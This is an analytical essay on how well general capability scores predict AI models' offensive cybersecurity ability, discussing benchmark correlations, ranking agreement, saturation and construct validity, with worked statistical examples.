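A single scale can fit these results if the Easy challenges have a slope about 2.6 times as steep as the Medium ones, evasion has a slope close to zero, and the Elite challenges are far too hard for both models. But with only two models, almost any pattern of gains would fit.

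Irregular assigned the difficulty levels in advance, and they don't match the results well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A level that mixes very easy challenges with nearly impossible ones will also have a shallow slope, because a better model can improve on few of them. The small gain on Medium challenges could therefore reflect how Irregular grouped them.

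A third model would test whether a single scale is enough. If it is, the model's gain in log-odds on Easy challenges should again be about 2.6 times its gain on Medium ones. If its log-odds gain is larger on Medium than on Easy, by more than chance could explain, a single scale can't describe both.

Changes in how models rank from one test to another are also hard to explain with a single scale, because a more capable model should do at least as well on every test. In Wang and colleagues' results, Mythos Preview built more exploits than GPT-5.5 for ordinary programs and the browser engine, but GPT-5.5 built more for the Linux kernel, 22 to 12. The kernel gap is about 1.8 times its standard error if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, so it could be due to chance. The models also ran in different harnesses, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and one may suit kernel work better.

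## Can security tasks stand in for general capability, or general scores for security tests?

Each can stand in for the other only in rough comparisons. General scores can help a tester decide which models to examine first, and security tasks give some idea of how well a model works without help. But neither reliably predicts how models of similar ability will rank on the other, and a low general score isn't enough to declare a model safe.

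The two substitutions also have different consequences when they fail. Using security tasks to measure general capability may lead someone to rank models wrongly or misjudge the pace of progress, while relying on general scores instead of security tests may lead them to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs.

### Security tasks as a measure of general capability

Security tasks test general capability fairly well because they require many general skills at once. Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, which describes the skills the company tests for, gives the example of a model that receives a long recording of network traffic, along with logs and configuration files. A capable model would write a program to sort through them, so the task also tests programming. Irregular adds that weak planning often holds AI systems back in security scenarios, although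 it doesn't count planning as a security skill.

AISI uses security tasks partly for this reason. It calls time horizons inexact predictors of performance but values them as a measure of autonomy that shows trends.

Security tasks leave out much of what general tests cover, such as advanced mathematics and understanding images. Security scores can also change for reasons unrelated to general capability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9% on Cybench because it refused most of the runs, and a few hundred practice examples raised the scores of small open models.

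Using security tasks to estimate general capability rarely saves money either. One run on an AISI range can use 100 million tokens, while most leading models already have published general scores. Security results are more useful as a substitute when a model lacks those scores. Epoch AI requires results on at least four benchmarks for a general ECI, but it can give a model with enough security results a Cyber ECI even if the model has no general ECI. A Cyber ECI of 155 means that the model does as well on security tests as Epoch AI would expect from a model with a general ECI of 155. The model's results on other subjects could be much better or worse.

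### General scores in place of security tests

Using general scores in place of security tests is more tempting than the reverse, because general scores cost little and are often available before anyone has run a security test. Irregular discusses the argument that, if coding skill and security ability are highly correlated, coding tests should already provide a lot of information about security ability.

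Irregular considers this "probably true" but still tests only distinct security skills, for three reasons. It sees no clear limit on what to include, since the same logic could justify testing a model's English. Its security tests already require some coding. It also thinks the industry already gives coding tests enough attention. These are sensible reasons for a security company to specialise, but they don't show that coding scores would be misleading.

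A coding score is probably a better substitute than a general one, since so much security work involves code. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI with separate scales for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations of Claude models did better at software engineering than their general ECI would suggest. They did worse at mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within a point of their general ECI in that subject. If security ability follows coding more closely than mathematics, the general ECI will tend to underrate Claude models on security.

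Claude Opus 5 shows how general scores can mislead about security ability. Anthropic rates it as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, describes the two models as comparable on many other evaluations, with Opus 5 sometimes ahead. SecurityWeek reports that on Anthropic's test using open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws nearly as often as Mythos 5 but was well behind at turning them into working exploits. Anthropic says it chose not to train Opus 5 on offensive security tasks.

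Mythos 5 and Opus 5 had similar general results, but Mythos 5 did better on security tasks. Someone who predicted Opus 5's security results from Mythos 5's would have overestimated Opus 5 and taken unnecessary precautions. The more dangerous mistake would have been to underestimate Mythos 5 by predicting its security results from Opus 5's.

These comparisons rely heavily on Anthropic's own tests, and "comparable on many evaluations" is a looser match than an equal score on one index, so Mythos 5 could be better at some general skill that exploit development needs. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its security tests. But Mythos 5.1 is newer, so some of that lead may come from general improvement.

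### How often the rankings agree

A high correlation still leaves many pairs of models in the wrong order. If general and security scores together follow a bivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the chance that two randomly chosen models have the same order on both is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where *r* is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians.

| Correlation | Chance of the same order |
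|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

Even at 0.9, the general scores put about one pair in seven in the wrong order. At 0.7 it is one pair in four.

These percentages average over all pairs, including easy ones such as a leading model and one from several years earlier. For a particular pair, the chance depends on the gap between their general scores:

chance = Φ(b × gap / (s√2))

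Here *b* is the number of security points that each general point predicts, *s* is the typical miss for one model, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, *b* was 1.8 and *s* was 8.7, which gives:

| Gap in general score | Chance that the higher-scoring model is better at security |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% |
| 2 points | 61% |
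| 5 points | 77% |
| 10 points | 93% |
| 20 points | over 99% |

General scores are therefore most reliable when the difference in security ability is already obvious, as it is between GPT-4o and the stronger Mythos Preview. Governments and developers mostly want to compare the current leading models, which are often only a few points apart. Among the seven most capable chat models in Ren and colleagues' data, where the correlation might fall to about 0.46, the first formula gives a 65% chance that general and security scores put two models in the same order.

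The second table also doesn't account for error in the general scores, which makes a small gap even less informative. A general score may also come from a different version of the model. AISI warns that its estimates of what leading models can do can change with later iterations of the same model, as happened with Mythos Preview.

### Why trends can agree when models don't

General progress may predict the overall pace of security progress better than it predicts any one model's security ability. The best evidence is AISI's time horizons for security tasks. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each point.

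In February 2026, AISI shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, from the 8 months it had estimated in November 2025. This raised the implied growth rate from about 2.8 times a year to nearly six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend.

AISI calculated a 4.2-month doubling time for software engineering from METR's results, excluding Mythos Preview. Including that model shortens it to 4 months. Both figures are closer to AISI's February estimate for security than its November estimate was. Software progress may therefore be a reasonable guide to how fast security ability is growing, although both trends are based on few models and the two organisations tested slightly different ones.

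But two trends can match while the individual scores behind them differ a lot. Suppose four invented models come out 4.5 months apart, each matching or beating the previous record on both kinds of task:

| Model | Security time horizon | Software time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| B | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| C | 40 minutes | 80 minutes |
| D | 160 minutes | 80 minutes |

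The best-fit exponential curve is identical for both columns and doubles every 4.5 months. Yet models C and D have the same software horizon, while D's security horizon is four times as long as C's. A trend line averages over models, so one model's strength at security can cancel out another's weakness. A doubling time also doesn't show how capable the models are. If every security horizon in the table were a tenth as long, the doubling time would still be 4.5 months.

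### Saturation

Saturation can prevent a test from producing a result. This happens when AISI removes the token limit from its time-horizon tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. The horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, so AISI can't calculate one for a model that solves even the longest tasks. With the limit, AISI can still calculate horizons for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but the upper ends of their error bars are very high.

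A test becomes much less precise well before every model reaches 100%. If a test has *n* independent tasks of equal difficulty, the standard error of the capability estimated from its score is about

1 / (α√(n × p × (1 − p)))

where *p* is the success rate and *α* is the slope from the ECI formula. With 40 tasks and a slope of 0.1, the standard error is about 3 ECI points for a model that solves half of them. It rises to 7 points at a success rate of 95%, and 16 points at 99%. A perfect score only puts a lower limit on the model's capability.

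Test designers can spread out the difficulty of the questions to cover a wider range of models. But as *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, when the number of questions is fixed, a wider spread leaves fewer questions at each level of difficulty, which makes the results noisier.

Whether a test is saturated also depends on the models being tested. Anthropic considers Cybench no longer informative enough about the leading models, but it can still measure improvement in weaker ones. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four other models solved only 17–27% of the challenges with ten attempts each. The report interprets these low scores as a limit of frontier models, but that interpretation is out of date because Opus 4.6 had already reached 93% with one attempt in February 2026.

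The highest achievable score can also be below 100%, because some tasks are faulty. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the flaws in CyberGym have descriptions that are too vague, and it suspects that the test is essentially saturated even after adjusting for this. Several tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were also near their ceilings, which helped make the two models look equal. The newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a large gap between them.

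Anyone using security tasks to track general capability would therefore have to keep replacing them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes new tests from Irregular, the security company Wiz and Vals AI. It also quotes Stanford's AI Index as warning that evaluations meant to last for years "are saturated in months". RAND recommends adding active defenders, which would make the tests harder and more realistic. General benchmarks saturate too, but the ECI's linked scale makes them easier to replace.

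### What a valid substitute has to show

Psychologists face a similar problem when they use questionnaires to measure traits such as openness, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies two of their criteria to AI benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly than tests of different abilities do (discriminant validity).

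The WMDP security quiz correlates highly with general capability, so it passes the first check as a substitute for general tests. But if security tests correlate as strongly with general tests as with each other, there is no statistical evidence that they measure a separate security ability.

Suppose a standardised security score is

0.8 × general capability + 0.4 × security skill + random error

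and the two abilities are unrelated. Two security tests of this kind would correlate at 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. A general test that correlates at 0.9 with general capability, and doesn't depend on security skill, would correlate with each of them at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The security skill is real in this example, but it shows up only as the difference between 0.80 and 0.72. If researchers estimated the two correlations from separate groups, each would need about 220 models for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Using the same models for both could reduce that number.

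Even familiar kinds of general ability, such as reasoning and knowledge, are hard to tell apart from benchmark rankings. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. The models' rankings on reasoning tests often agreed as closely with their rankings on knowledge tests as with their rankings on other reasoning tests.

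Scores on two tests can also correlate because the tests share a format. Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. The WMDP security quiz and MMLU are both multiple-choice, so some of the link between security knowledge and general capability could come from skill at multiple-choice questions. That effect may be small, since the clearest divide was between answers graded by another language model and all other formats. They also left out multi-turn tasks, so their results don't show whether CTF challenges and cyber ranges are easier to distinguish from general tests.

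Kearns instead questions what a general score measures. A standard factor analysis of results from 4,395 models on a set of reasoning puzzles found one dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that this factor is best explained as a proxy for model size, which seems too strong because size explained only about 47% of the variation in the factor. But if general scores do largely reflect size, they will miss differences in what developers trained their models to do, which may be what separates Opus 5 from Mythos 5.

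A substitute must also cover the important parts of what it replaces, a property that *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls content validity. The eight security benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* include tasks such as rating the severity of flaws, attributing attacks to known groups and choosing countermeasures. None of these requires a model to carry out an attack, so even a perfect average on the benchmarks would be a poor substitute for testing on a cyber range.

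### Where a rough substitute is enough

General scores are good enough for deciding which models to test first. In the earlier example, a model ten points behind the leader has about a 7% chance of being better at security, so testing it can usually wait. Testers should test a model sooner if it is unusually good at coding or its developer has trained it on security tasks.

General scores also help testers spot results that need checking. In the same example, a gap of 30 points between the predicted security score and a lower actual score would be more than three times the typical miss. The model may have refused the tasks, or the test environment may have been broken. A score far above the prediction could mean that the solutions had leaked, or that the model had extra security training.

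Testers then have to read the records of the runs to find the cause. Anthropic did this when Claude Sonnet 4.6 unexpectedly improved on the Firefox test after the two most exploitable flaws were removed. A few records suggested that the model recognised those two flaws as promising but couldn't exploit them. Without them, it explored the other flaws more thoroughly and had more success.

The evidence doesn't justify using a general score to declare a model below a danger threshold. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at a security score of 70, and a model's general score predicts 60. With a typical prediction error of 8.7 points, the model still has a 13% chance of being above the threshold. If developers skipped security tests for ten such models, the chance that at least one was above the threshold would be about 74%, assuming the errors are independent. The risk could be higher for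 a new model, because the prediction is based on older models that may have had less security training.

Anthropic reported four security evaluations of Claude Sonnet 5 in depth rather than relying on general scores, even though it hadn't optimised the model for security. It found Sonnet 5 significantly less capable than Mythos 5. It then gave the model safeguards similar to those for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which are more capable at security than Sonnet 5.
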